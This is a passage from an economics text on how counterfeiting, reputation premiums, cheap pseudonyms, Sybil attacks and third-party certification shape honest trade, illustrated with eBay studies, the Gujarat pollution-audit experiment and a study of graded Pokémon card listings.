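The improvement did not last. Fung and Shao report that fakes rose from well below 100 per million genuine notes for most of the 1990s to almost 500 in 2004. The Bank of Canada responded with more secure notes, training for retailers and the withdrawal of older designs. Its plastic notes cost 23 cents each to make, compared with 10 cents for the previous series, but last about four times as long. Banks, shops and vending companies spent an estimated $100 million adapting their machines to the new notes, so receivers paid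 part of the cost of making notes easier to check.

By 2024 the Canadian rate had fallen to 9 passed fakes per million genuine notes, well below the Bank of Canada's target of 30. Provisional figures in the RCMP's *Statistics pertaining to counterfeit Canadian currency* (2026) show passed fakes nearly doubling from 22,478 in 2024 to 42,175 in 2025, which would be about 17 per million if the number of genuine notes stayed the same. Police seized another 143,004 fakes in 2025. Seizures made up 77 per cent of all fakes, passed and seized, compared with 18 per cent in 2014. Over the same period, offset printing, which needs a press, went from almost nothing to 60 per cent of all fakes. One would expect this shift if better notes had pushed forgers towards equipment that is harder to hide, although a few large raids can also swing the number of seizures.

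Fakes are rare elsewhere too. Judson estimates that about one American note in 80,000 is fake at any moment, and at most one in 40,000. An estimate for 2005 was one in 10,000. Part of the difference comes from new evidence that a fake lasts only about a month, but the value of passed fakes also grew much more slowly than the value of currency in circulation, reaching $102 million in the 2023 fiscal year.

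The European Central Bank's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026) reported that 444,000 fakes were withdrawn from circulation in 2025, or 14 per million genuine notes. Britain found about 200,000 that year, or roughly 40 per million, according to the Bank of England's *Counterfeit banknotes*. Bira (2026), a British association of independent retailers, noted that the 2025 total was double the 99,000 found in 2024, the lowest in more than thirty years. These counts cover fakes found over a year, so they are not directly comparable with Judson's estimate of fakes in circulation at one time.

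### How much of an asset people will accept

Receivers can also protect themselves by refusing high-value notes. In 2001 a forgery operation in Windsor, Ontario, put about 70,000 fake $100 notes into circulation. Soon after the press reported it, 15 per cent of retailers between Windsor and Montréal put up signs refusing $50 or $100 notes, according to the Bank of Canada. These shops also turned away customers with genuine notes.

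Li, Rocheteau and Weill (2011), in *Liquidity and the Threat of Fraudulent Assets*, derive such limits from the cost of forgery. A buyer acquires an asset today in the hope of using it in a later trade. The buyer can instead pay a fixed cost, k, to fake as much of the asset as they like. Sellers cannot tell fakes from genuine units, but they know what faking costs. They accept an offer of d units with certainty only if:

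d ≤ k / (φ − β + βσ)

φ is the asset's price today, β is the present value of a genuine unit's payout, and σ is the chance that the buyer finds a seller to trade with. Holding a genuine unit costs the buyer φ − β, any excess of the price over the value of the payout. With probability σ the buyer also gives the unit up in a trade, which costs another β. The denominator is therefore the expected cost of offering one genuine unit. As long as d times that cost is no more than k, faking saves the buyer nothing, so the seller can accept without checking.

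If the buyer is certain to trade, σ is 1 and the condition becomes φd ≤ k, so the most that people will accept in one trade is the cost of faking the asset. If faking costs 500, a buyer can pay up to 500 with it. If the chance of trading is only a half, and the asset sells for exactly the value of its payout, the limit rises to 1,000. A forger pays the full 500 in advance but can use the fakes only half the time, so it takes a larger trade to make forgery worthwhile. An asset that changes hands more often therefore has a lower limit. A higher price also lowers the limit, because genuine units then cost more to hold.

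Buyers in this model never offer more than sellers are certain to accept, so nobody makes a fake. The damage is the larger trades that do not happen, much like the lost sales of good cars in Akerlof's market. The number of fakes would be zero even if the threat of forgery prevented a great deal of trade.

Assets with identical payouts can also have different prices because some are easier to fake. Suppose three assets are each certain to pay 1 next year, which is worth 0.95 today, and the chance of trading is one half. People are short of assets to pay with, and would give an extra 0.05 for one they could spend freely. If faking one buyer's whole holding of an asset would cost at least 0.525 per unit, the asset sells for 1. If it would cost 0.5 per unit, the asset sells for 0.975. At 0.475 or less, the asset sells for 0.95, and below 0.475 buyers can pay with only part of what they hold.

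The limit depends on faking having a fixed cost, such as a press that a forger has to buy but can then use to print any amount. Li and colleagues find that if each fake also costs enough to make, sellers may sometimes refuse a trade altogether as well as limiting its size. In a 2012 presentation of the work, they also let the cost of faking vary by chance, so that some buyers can fake for free and fakes do circulate. Sellers still accept offers up to a limit, but they discount every unit by the chance that it is fake. If one buyer in ten can fake for free, 100 units buy only as much as 90 genuine ones would.

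## Reputation and the cost of starting again under a new name

Customers know which shop sold them a bad kettle, whereas people who receive a fake banknote can rarely trace the forger. If the customers stop buying there, the shop loses its profit on every kettle they would have bought later. This lost profit is part of the seller's cost of falsehood, and economists compare it to a bond, a deposit that a seller forfeits by cheating.

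Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when such a bond can work without courts to enforce promises. In their model, sellers place no value on honesty, and buyers learn a product's quality only by using it. Buyers also tell each other everything, so a seller who cheats one customer loses them all. Even so, every seller cheats if competition has pushed prices down to cost, because a seller who makes nothing on honest sales loses nothing when the customers leave. Buyers expect this and pay only for the lowest quality, much as in Akerlof's market.

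Honest dealing therefore requires a price above cost. Klein and Leffler trace the idea to Adam Smith, who observed in 1776 that goldsmiths and jewellers earned more than other equally skilled workers because customers had to trust them with precious metals.

### The premium that keeps a seller honest

Suppose a seller sells one kettle per period. A good kettle costs 10 to make and a shoddy one costs 6, so cheating saves 4 per kettle. Buyers take n periods to discover the cheating, and after that they pay no more than 6, which leaves the seller no profit. Let r be the interest rate per period and m the premium, the amount by which the price of a good kettle exceeds 10.

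A cheat gains 4 in each of the first n periods and loses m in every period afterwards. Valued at the moment of discovery, the savings with interest come to 4 × ((1 + r)^n − 1) × (1 + r)/r, and the lost premiums come to m × (1 + r)/r. Cheating doesn't pay if the second sum is at least as large as the first, so the smallest premium that keeps the seller honest is:

premium = saving from cheating × ((1 + r)^n − 1)

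With an interest rate of 5 per cent, the results are as follows.

| Periods before buyers find out | Premium | Price of a good kettle | What a newcomer invests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 10.20 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 1.11 | 11.11 | 18.2 |
| 10 | 2.52 | 12.52 | 32.4 |
| 20 | 6.61 | 16.61 | 52.3 |

The formula follows from a model in Shapiro (1980), *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, which appeared in a journal in 1983. The last column comes from the part of that model about new sellers. Buyers will pay a newcomer only 6 because it has no record, so a newcomer who makes good kettles loses 4 on each until buyers discover their quality. If that takes one period, the newcomer loses 4 and then earns 0.20 in every later period, which is worth exactly 4 at an interest rate of 5 per cent. The premium only repays what the seller spent on building a reputation, although it looks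 like excess profit.

Quality is costly to verify when buyers discover faults late. Buyers can check a kettle only by using it and waiting, and they pay for the wait through a higher price. Shapiro shows that faults buyers often miss, such as those in safety features, also raise the price. If buyers have only a one in ten chance of noticing a shoddy kettle in each period, the premium rises from 0.20 to 2. Long gaps between purchases have the same effect, because a seller who expects the next order in ten years has little reason to worry about losing it. Reputation should therefore work better for restaurant meals, which people buy often, than for roofs.

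A legal minimum standard lowers the premium by limiting what a cheat can save. If the worst kettle allowed by law cost 8 to make instead of 6, the saving would be 2, and the premium with a ten-period delay would fall from 2.52 to 1.26. Buyers of good kettles would gain, but people who wanted the kettle that costs 6 to make could no longer buy one.

Some cheats also sell far more than an honest seller would before buyers catch on. If a cheat sells X kettles in one period for every one an honest seller would sell, the premium needed to deter cheating is 4X/(21 − X). At X = 10 it is 3.64, at X = 20 it is 80, and from X = 21 no premium is large enough. Klein and Leffler's equivalent limit, at an interest rate of 5 per cent, is that cheating must not add more than 20 times the seller's honest output. A shop with a counter rarely comes near that limit, but a website that can take thousands of orders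 in a weekend might.

Competition does not remove the premium. Klein and Leffler argue that sellers instead compete by spending it on things they could not resell if the business closed, such as advertising. Buyers can take this spending as a sign that the seller has a lot to lose, even if the advertisements contain no information about the product.

### When a new name costs nothing

Klein and Leffler assume that a seller that has lost its customers cannot return to the trade under a new name. Online, registering a new name often takes only a minute. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online support group. When members found her out, she moved on to other groups with other stories.

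If buyers trusted new kettle sellers and paid them 10.20, a cheat could sell shoddy kettles under a different name in every period and save 4 each time. Paying newcomers only 6 removes the gain from changing names. When changing names is free, the bond therefore works only if buyers distrust sellers with no record, including the honest ones.

Friedman and Resnick calculated the loss this distrust causes. In their model, members of a community meet in random pairs each round. If they treat each other well, each gains 1. If one exploits the other, the exploiter gains 2 and the victim loses 1. If both try to exploit each other, neither gains anything. Everyone can see what each name has done before. Some members leave after every round, and newcomers replace them.

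When names are permanent, members can sustain almost complete cooperation by punishing anyone who misbehaved in the previous round and treating everyone else well. If members can change names freely, however, an offender can escape punishment by returning under a new one. The community could threaten to stop cooperating after a single offence, but then one malicious member, or one person who hit the wrong key, would end cooperation for everyone.

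Under the best rule found in "The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms", newcomers treat established members well, and established members exploit newcomers some of the time. If a tenth of a large community leaves after each round, established members have to exploit newcomers in 58 per cent of their meetings. A newcomer's average payoff in the first round is then −0.05, compared with 1.06 for an established member. Someone who cheats gains 1 immediately but loses 1.11 in the next round by returning as a newcomer. Because the cheater has a 90 per cent chance of still being in the community, the expected loss is about 1, which cancels the gain.

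The dues reduce the community's total payoff by about 5 per cent of what full cooperation would yield, or 11 per cent if a fifth of members leave after each round. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other rule can do much better if a few members are malicious or make mistakes. Honest newcomers bear most of this loss, although those who stay long enough recover some of it from later arrivals. In practice, dues can mean that a seller waits for a new buyer's cheque to clear before posting the goods, or that the person without a reputation sends first when people trade cards for the game *Magic*.

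An entry fee would collect the dues in money without waste, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheats can exclude poor honest people. Friedman and Resnick consider a community in which money matters a hundred times less to wealthy members than to poor ones. If a tenth of members leave after each round, the fee must be about 111 to deter the wealthy, but a poor member's entire stay is worth about 10.

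"The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" proposes that an intermediary give each person a single certified name per community. A blind signature would let the intermediary certify a name without seeing it, much as someone can sign a letter through a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. People could still use uncertified names, but others would treat them as likely cheats. Newcomers with certified names would not have to accept worse treatment at first. Somebody still has to check that each applicant is a real person who has not applied before, so the proposal replaces distrust of newcomers with the cost of verifying each person once.

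### One party posing as many

A person who holds several names at once can do more damage than one who takes a series of new names, because they can use some names to vouch for others. Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, studied this problem in networks of computers owned by strangers. Such a network may keep copies of a file on several machines in case one fails or gives false data, but the copies give no protection if a single computer poses as all the machines. Douceur called this forging of multiple identities a Sybil attack.

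A member of such a network can test identities by giving each one a task that takes resources, such as storing a large amount of data or solving a computational puzzle. Douceur proved that an attacker with 50 times the resources of the weakest honest machine can then pass as 50 machines. If the tests are not simultaneous, the attacker can reuse the same resources for each one and pass as any number of machines.

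Requiring existing members to vouch for new ones doesn't prevent false identities. If a network admits anyone whom ten members vouch for, ten colluding members can bring in as many false identities as they like. Even one weak machine can acquire many identities if honest members accept newcomers at different times. Among 1,000 honest members, it can present a different identity to each group of ten and get all 100 admitted.

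Douceur concluded that large networks cannot rule out Sybil attacks without a trusted authority that certifies identities. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, about half of the papers on the subject either recommended certification or offered no solution. An authority also has to ensure that each party gets only one certificate, the same check Friedman and Resnick's intermediary would have to make.

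### What happened to sellers on eBay

The auction site eBay let buyers and sellers rate each other after a sale, and anyone could register again and start with no ratings. By the mid-2000s at least 15 studies had compared its sellers' ratings with their prices, with mixed results. One found that sellers of golf clubs with more than 675 positive ratings earned $45.76 more per sale than new sellers, over 10 per cent of the average price. Another found that a third negative rating cut the price of collectible coins by 11 per cent. Others found that positive ratings had no effect. Jin and Kato found that negative ratings made sports cards harder to sell unless a professional had graded the card.

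Comparing sellers with different ratings can mislead, because those with good ratings may also have better goods and write better descriptions. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, avoided this problem with an experiment. One of them, John Swanson, was an established eBay dealer in vintage postcards. He prepared matched pairs of lots and sold one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his usual name and the other under a new one. Buyers were willing to pay more for the lots under his usual name, by 8.1 per cent of the selling price.

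This directly measures the discount an honest newcomer has to accept, although it comes from one dealer in one kind of goods. The discount can be a weak deterrent to outright theft. A seller who takes the money, sends nothing and starts again under a new name gains up to the full price of the item. At 8.1 per cent per sale, the discount would have to last for more than twelve sales to cancel that gain, and longer if the seller robbed several buyers before anyone complained.

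In a second experiment, Resnick and colleagues compared new sellers with and without negative ratings and found that one or two negative ratings made no difference to what buyers would pay. This surprised them, but it is what one would expect if buyers already treat a blank record as a bad sign. A seller can always swap a bad record for a blank one, so a bad record should not be worth much less. Buyers may also have missed the complaints, since eBay displayed only the number of users who had left positive ratings minus the number who had left negative ones.

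Established sellers had more to lose. Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed eBay sellers and found that weekly sales went from growing by 5 per cent to shrinking by 8 per cent after a seller's first negative rating. At those rates, a seller with 100 sales a week would have about 72 after four weeks instead of 122. Later negative ratings arrived 25 per cent faster and did much less harm.

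Sellers with worse reputations were also more likely to leave, and sellers received more negative ratings than usual just before they left. This fits the theory's account of a seller who stops protecting a reputation and profits from it by cheating. But sellers who were ill or going out of business may also have neglected their last few orders, so the pattern alone does not prove deliberate cheating.

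A change in eBay's rules gives better evidence that reputation affects how sellers behave. Until May 2008, a seller could answer a buyer's complaint with a negative rating. eBay said that sellers retaliated this way eight times as often as buyers did, and that fear of retaliation kept buyers from leaving honest ratings. From that month, sellers could leave buyers only positive ratings or none.

Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, measured the effect on about 15,000 eBay users. They used a separate set of anonymous ratings, from one to five stars, which eBay had introduced a year earlier, because the new rule did not itself distort them. The average rose from 4.71 to 4.76. Because ratings were bunched near the top, this was like moving from about the 40th to the 60th percentile of sellers. Sellers with ratings below the median improved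 by 0.09 and those above it by 0.03.

The rule change did not lead more sellers to leave eBay, so Klein and colleagues attribute the improvement to existing sellers taking more care, not to bad sellers giving up. Among the 470 complaints they read from before the change, the most common were about poor communication (43 per cent) and goods that never arrived (38 per cent). Klein and colleagues argue that most of the complaints concerned behaviour that sellers could easily change.

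A seller who re-registered under a new name would have counted as leaving, so the change does not seem to have led many sellers to do that either. However, the results cover only sellers who received at least ten of the anonymous ratings in a year, and those sellers had names worth keeping. We can learn little from them about people who opened an account to cheat a few buyers and disappear.

### Ratings that sellers can buy or forge

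Ratings are claims too, and a seller gains from false ones. Klein and colleagues cite Anderson and Magruder, who found in 2012 that an extra half star on the review site Yelp made restaurants sell out 19 percentage points more often. In 2002, Ba and Pavlou inserted different rating records into real auction listings and asked people how much they would pay. According to Resnick and colleagues, people trusted sellers with better records more and offered to pay them more, especially for expensive goods. The sellers had not earned these records, so the experiment also indicates what a convincing forgery would be worth.

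Suppose buyers will pay 10.20 for a kettle from any seller with 50 good ratings, and a newcomer with forged ratings can sell 100 shoddy kettles before the first complaint. The newcomer makes 4.20 on each, or 420 in total, so forgery pays if a fake rating costs less than 8.40. If buyers take ten periods to discover shoddy kettles, the premium is higher and the cheating lasts longer, so forgery pays at any cost up to about 106 per rating. The premium that keeps established sellers honest therefore also adds to the forger's profit, and it is largest for the products that buyers find hardest to judge.

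Honest sellers lose when buyers lower their offers to allow for forgery. If one well-rated seller in twenty were a forger and buyers reduced their offers by a twentieth of 4.20, the price of a good kettle would fall from 10.20 to 9.99, which is below its cost. Good kettles would stay on the market only if some buyers valued them enough to pay more.

Marketplaces can make ratings harder to forge. eBay's score counted each user's opinion only once, so a forger needed a separate account for every rating, which is a small Sybil attack. From 2000 eBay also required every rating to relate to a particular transaction. A seller who can buy their own goods through a second account can still forge ratings cheaply, because they lose only the marketplace's fee.

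Sellers could also earn real ratings in a misleading way. eBay added people's ratings as buyers to their ratings as sellers, so someone could buy a few dozen cheap items, pay promptly and then start selling with a good score. Cabral and Hortacsu (2004), in an earlier version of their study, called this buying a reputation. In their model, better sellers had more to gain from it, and the eBay data were broadly consistent with that prediction. Buyers may therefore still learn something from a purchased record, if bad sellers expect to lose it too soon to recover the expense.

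Paying customers for reviews can work as a signal for the same reason, if the payment does not depend on what the review says. Suppose a seller pays 1 for each review, a good review brings in 2 of extra profit and a bad one costs 10. A seller who satisfies 95 per cent of customers gains 0.40 per review on average, while one who satisfies half of them loses 5. Only the good seller will make the offer, so buyers can infer from it that the seller is good before they read any reviews. *Buying Reputation as a Signal of Quality* applies this idea to an online marketplace. The payment also gives customers a reason to write reviews, which mostly benefit other people. If the seller pays only for praise, the signal disappears, because a good review then costs both sellers the same and the bad seller no longer risks an honest bad review.

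## Certification: paying a third party to check

A seller with no track record has to accept low prices until buyers learn that the goods are sound. A certificate can substitute for that record by showing buyers the result of a third party's check. It also avoids repeated checks. If ten people each pay a mechanic 100 to inspect the same used car, they spend 1,000 in total, but one inspection with a published result costs 100.

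A buyer who relies on a certificate has not checked anything, so certification moves trust from the seller to the certifier. Buyers gain only if the certifier is more trustworthy than the sellers, or easier to keep honest.

Stahl and Strausz (2010) argue in *Who Should Pay for Certification?* that a certificate works as an inspection when buyers pay for it and as a signal when sellers do, and that society is better off when sellers pay. Buyers learn from an inspection only if they pay for it, but they can also learn something from a seller's lack of a certificate. Stahl and Strausz (2017) found that a certifier paid by buyers would set its price to keep the market as opaque as possible, because it earns more when buyers are unsure of quality.

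### What silence reveals

Grossman and Milgrom's disclosure theory explains why a missing certificate is informative. When proof is free, sellers provide it one after another, from the best down to the worst, a process economists call unravelling.

A fee stops this process partway. *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz 2004) models a market in which quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth. If a certificate costs 0.1 and nobody has one, every product sells for 0.5, so sellers with quality above 0.6 would pay to prove it. The remaining products would then average 0.3, so everyone above 0.4 would certify, and the average would fall again. The process stops at a quality of 0.2. Products below that level sell for 0.1, their average quality, and a seller at exactly 0.2 receives 0.1 with or without the certificate, after the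 fee. For any fee p up to 0.5, the cut-off is 2p.

Sellers as a group lose from this, because the products are worth the same as before but four sellers in five now pay a fee. Only sellers with quality above 0.6 are better off than they would be without the certifier. A seller with quality 0.5 used to receive 0.5 and now keeps 0.4 after paying the fee, because staying silent would bring in only 0.1.

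Unravelling also stops early if some honest sellers have no proof to show, as Dye pointed out in 1985. Suppose certificates are free but one seller in ten cannot get one, whatever the quality of the product. Bad sellers can then pass for members of this group. Everyone below 0.24 keeps quiet, and all uncertified products sell for 0.24. If half the sellers cannot get a certificate, the cutoff and the price are both 0.41. *How to Sell Hard Information* (Haghpanah, Ali and colleagues, 2020) adds a case studied by Shavell, in which buyers do not know what a test would cost a given seller, so a seller may be silent only because the test was expensive. The unravelling argument also assumes that nobody can fake the evidence.

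Harbaugh and To note that sellers often keep quiet in practice. Making disclosure compulsory can backfire, however, if sellers do not know their own quality until they take a test. Matthews and Postlewaite showed in 1985 that when sellers may hide a result, they all take the test and reveal what it found, because buyers take silence as bad news. When sellers must publish every result, none of them takes the test, because buyers know that an untested seller has no result to hide and will pay the average price.

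### Certifiers that reveal very little

In Strausz's model, if testing is free, an honest certifier who reports exact quality earns the most by charging 0.25 for a certificate. Half the sellers then buy one, and the certifier earns an average of 0.125 per product, counting those that aren't certified.

A monopoly certifier can earn far more by revealing less. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, found that in a class of markets its most profitable policy is to reveal only whether quality meets a minimal standard. Suppose nearly every product passes, and buyers believe that a product without a certificate is worthless. A certified product then sells for about the average value, 0.5, so even the seller of a very poor product will pay 0.49 for a certificate. The certifier collects almost the whole value of the goods, and buyers learn almost nothing. Lizzeri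 also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure.

Coarse grades are weak evidence that a certifier is greedy, because one that only wanted to inform the public might also choose them. In *Coarse Grades*, Harbaugh and Rasmusen explain that more sellers take part when the result is a simple pass. The voluntary American "Energy Star" label shows only that an appliance meets a standard for low energy use, while the compulsory "EnergyGuide" label gives the exact consumption.

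In Lizzeri's model, sellers know the quality of what they sell, and buyers can see who has taken the test. Haghpanah and colleagues asked whether a certifier could still profit when sellers initially know no more than buyers and can take the test in secret. Suppose an asset is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0. The certifier tests it for free, tells only the seller the result, and charges 0.49 to publish it.

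If buyers expected sellers not to take the test, they would pay 0.5 for an asset without a published result. But a seller who took it would have an even chance of finding that the asset was worth 1, and would then keep 0.51 after paying to publish the result. Sellers therefore take the test. Buyers realise this and pay nothing for an asset without a published result. The seller gets 0.51 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 0.255, compared with 0.5 if the certifier did not exist. The certifier earns the other 0.245.

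A certifier can earn more from a less accurate test. Suppose half of the good assets score 1, the other half share a score of 0.83 with a tenth of the bad assets, and the remaining bad ones score 0. Sellers will pay 0.49 to publish either of the higher scores, so 55 per cent of sellers pay instead of 50 per cent, and the certifier earns about 0.27. The best test that Haghpanah and colleagues found spreads scores over a continuous range. A certifier could in theory take nearly everything by charging in advance for an accurate test, but then there is also an equilibrium in which buyers expect no tests and nobody pays for one.

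Haghpanah and colleagues conclude that a profitable certification industry is not in itself evidence that certificates benefit anyone else. In their model and in Strausz's, every product is sold anyway, so certificates only transfer money between the parties. Certificates create value when good products would otherwise go unsold, as in Akerlof's car market, or when sellers decide how good to make their products. Albano and Lizzeri (2001) studied the second case in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* and found that a certifier leads sellers to raise quality, though not to the level they would choose if buyers could see quality for themselves.

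### The price of an honest certifier

Certifiers can also lie. Strausz mentions the accounting firm Andersen, which approved the false accounts of the energy company Enron, and a German laboratory whose unreliable tests for BSE led the government to recall the meat of 26,000 cattle in 2002. He asks what a certifier must earn to resist bribes if buyers discover true quality after each purchase and never again believe a certifier who has deceived them.

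One seller arrives in each period. The worst seller can sell an uncertified product for p, the average value of products below the cut-off of 2p. With a false certificate of top quality the product would sell for 1, so this seller will pay a bribe of up to 1 − p. An honest certifier earns (1 − 2p)(p − c) per period, where c is the cost of a test. It loses that income for good if it takes the bribe. At an interest rate of r per period, it stays honest if:

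(1 − 2p)(p − c) / r ≥ λ(1 − p)

λ is the share of the bribe's value that reaches the certifier. It is 1 for cash and less for indirect rewards, such as the other business that Andersen allegedly received from Enron. The table assumes that tests are free and that λ is 1.

| Fee (p) | Sellers who certify | Honest profit per period | Largest bribe | Highest interest rate at which the certifier stays honest |
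|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90% | 0.045 | 0.95 | 4.7% |
| 0.10 | 80% | 0.080 | 0.90 | 8.9% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 0.125 | 0.75 | 16.7% |
| 0.29 | 42% | 0.122 | 0.71 | 17.2% |
| 0.40 | 20% | 0.080 | 0.60 | 13.3% |

A certifier who charges a low fee is the easiest to corrupt, because it has little profit to lose. The fee that best protects honesty is 0.29, which is higher than the most profitable fee, 0.25. Raising the fee slightly above 0.25 reduces the certifier's profit only a little, and it shrinks the bribe because uncertified products sell for more. If the interest rate is 17 per cent, buyers can trust a certifier who charges 0.29 but not one who charges 0.25.

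Interest rates this high matter only to a certifier with few jobs, since the rate covers the time between one seller and the next. That is why Strausz expects certification to be concentrated among a few certifiers. If two certifiers share the work equally, each earns half the honest profit but could still take the full bribe, so the highest interest rate at which each stays honest is halved. The same reasoning explains why producers pay an outsider instead of building their own reputations. If three producers take turns to sell, buyers can rely on their word only at interest rates up to 14.5 per cent per period, whereas a certifier who works for all three can stay honest at rates up to 17.2 per cent.

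*Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that the certifier in Lizzeri's model, which reveals almost nothing about quality, has no bribery problem because it has no better certificate to sell. But if producers choose their quality, such a certifier gives them no reason to improve it.

Strausz applied his result to the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which made American accounting firms separate auditing from consulting. The separation was meant to remove a hidden form of bribe. He argued that it could also weaken auditors' incentive to be honest, because they would have less future income to lose by cheating. His model does not determine which effect is larger.

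### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Strausz's certifier fears losing customers who want the truth, but a firm that hires an auditor because the law requires it may want a false report. In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit by a private firm, which each factory chose and paid. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant should have cost about 40,000 to carry out. Some auditors evidently did not take all the readings they reported. The regulator did little with the reports because it did not believe them.

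Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. For about half of the plants they made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings on unannounced visits.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. It ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

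The other plants kept the old system. Near the end, the colleges also took readings at some of those plants. Under this system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, but the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Auditors placed 73 per cent of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where the colleges found only 19 per cent.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced such false reports by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems in the same year reported more pollution under the new one, so better auditors joining the new system cannot explain the difference.

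Six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the dirtiest plants had cut their emissions. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues explain that the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so even truthful reports gave a plant slightly above it little reason to clean up.

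The experiment could not show which of the four changes mattered most. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped, but every auditor received it at the same time. Duflo and colleagues also argue that single changes would probably fail. With fixed pay but no back-checks, a factory could still bribe its auditor, and with back-checks but no random assignment, an auditor could still win business through a reputation for leniency.

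The regulator extended the reform to the whole state in 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network behind the study, describes software that assigns auditors at random, so neither officials nor auditors can choose the assignments. The experiment also needed someone to check the auditors. It kept that cost down by repeating only one reading in five and by using colleges that were never paid to audit these factories.

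### A seller's word or a certificate

Certification is often voluntary, so sellers can either pay for a certificate or rely on their reputation. Kido and Ohtsubo (2026), in *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms*, studied this choice in 960,029 fixed-price eBay listings of Pokémon trading cards from 60,386 sellers. A card's price depends on its condition, which buyers cannot judge from a listing. Sellers can pay the grading company PSA to inspect a card, or they can write "near mint" in the title for free. In the second half of 2025, 4 per cent of listings had a PSA grade of 7 or more out of 10, 33 per cent had the seller's own grade, and 63 per cent made no claim.

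Sellers with better feedback graded more cards themselves and had fewer certified. Valuable cards were more likely to be certified, and cheap ones were more likely to have the seller's own grade. For each extra point on the researchers' reputation scale, a little less than one standard deviation, the card value at which sellers turned to certification was about 27 per cent higher.

Kido and Ohtsubo explain this with a signalling model. A card in top condition is worth V and any other card is worth nothing. A share π of cards is in top condition, and a card with no claim sells for the average value of a card, πV. Buyers always discover a false claim after the sale, and their complaints cost the seller φρ, where ρ is the seller's reputation, from 0 to 1, and φ measures how much a damaged reputation hurts the seller. A certificate costs c, and only a card in top condition can get one.

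The owner of a bad card gets πV by making no claim. A false claim that buyers believe brings in V − φρ. Honesty pays if πV is at least V − φρ, so buyers can believe every self-graded card up to a value of:

V = φρ / (1 − π)

The reputation works as a bond, and a larger bond covers a more valuable card.

Above that value, some owners of bad cards lie, and buyers discount the claim until lying pays no more than silence. The price of a self-graded card is then πV + φρ, so an honest owner receives that amount too. Certification leaves the owner V − c, which is more if:

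V > φρ / (1 − π) + c / (1 − π)

With π = 0.3, φ = 0.5, c = 0.2 and a reputation of 0.8, the two boundaries are 0.4/0.7 ≈ 0.57 and 0.6/0.7 ≈ 0.86. The table shows what the owner of a top card would receive on either side of each boundary.

| Card's value (V) | By self-grading | By certifying, after the fee | Best choice | False-claim rate among self-graded cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | Self-grade | 0% |
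| 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.50 | Self-grade | 13% |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.80 | Certify | No self-graded cards |

A seller with no reputation cannot make a fully believable claim about any card, and certifies every card worth more than 0.29. A seller with the maximum reputation can make fully believable claims about cards worth up to 0.71, and certifies only those worth more than 1.

Owners of top cards certify when (1 − π)V is greater than φρ + c, so the decision depends on the sum of the cost of falsehood and the cost of checking, not their ratio. If either cost rises, buyers rely on the seller's word for more valuable cards. But a higher cost of falsehood makes that word more reliable, while a higher cost of checking only lets more doubtful claims go unchecked. Between the boundaries, the false-claim rate can rise as high as c/V, the same rate as in the inspection game, where it is the cost of a check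 divided by the loss from a false claim.

The model assumes that buyers notice every false grade, which favours sellers' own claims, and that graders charge the same fee for every card. If buyers noticed only half of all false grades, the first boundary would fall by half, to 0.29. Real graders charge more for valuable cards, which would widen the gap between the boundaries as reputation rises.

The model also suggests how honest newcomers can avoid some of the losses that Friedman and Resnick described. If new sellers of cards worth 0.5 cannot certify them, buyers expect many false claims, and complaints about those claims reduce any reputation that starts below 0.2 to zero. With certificates, a new seller can certify top cards, collect good feedback and rely on it later. Kido and Ohtsubo did not follow sellers over time, so their data cannot test this prediction.

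The prices only partly fit the model. As it predicts, reputation raised the price of self-graded cards. Among cards that sold, each extra point of reputation added about 8 per cent to the price relative to the card's market price. But each point also lowered the relative price of certified cards by about 7 per cent, whereas the model predicts no effect because buyers rely on the grader.

Kido and Ohtsubo suggest that sellers with good reputations price certified cards lower to sell more of them. Those sellers did sell a larger share of their certified cards, which left their expected margins similar to other sellers'. The model cannot produce such discounts, because its sellers always find a buyer at the highest price buyers will accept. The listings also do not show whether cards called "near mint" really were, so the study gives stronger support to the model's account of when sellers make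 claims than to its account of when those claims are true.

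## Networks that enforce honesty through personal ties

Marketplaces such as eBay collect and publish complaints about sellers. In a village or a close-knit trade, people spread complaints by talking, and a merchant who cheats one partner may lose the business of others he never cheated. People also value personal ties for their own sake, so a cheat risks losing friends as well as customers. Both losses add to the cost of falsehood.

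### How fast and how truthfully news spreads

Suppose a merchant makes one deal a month, dealing with twenty partners in turn, so he meets each one every twenty months. An honest deal earns him 1 and cheating earns him 1 + g. A deal next month is worth 95 per cent as much to him as a deal today, partly because he may have left the trade by then.

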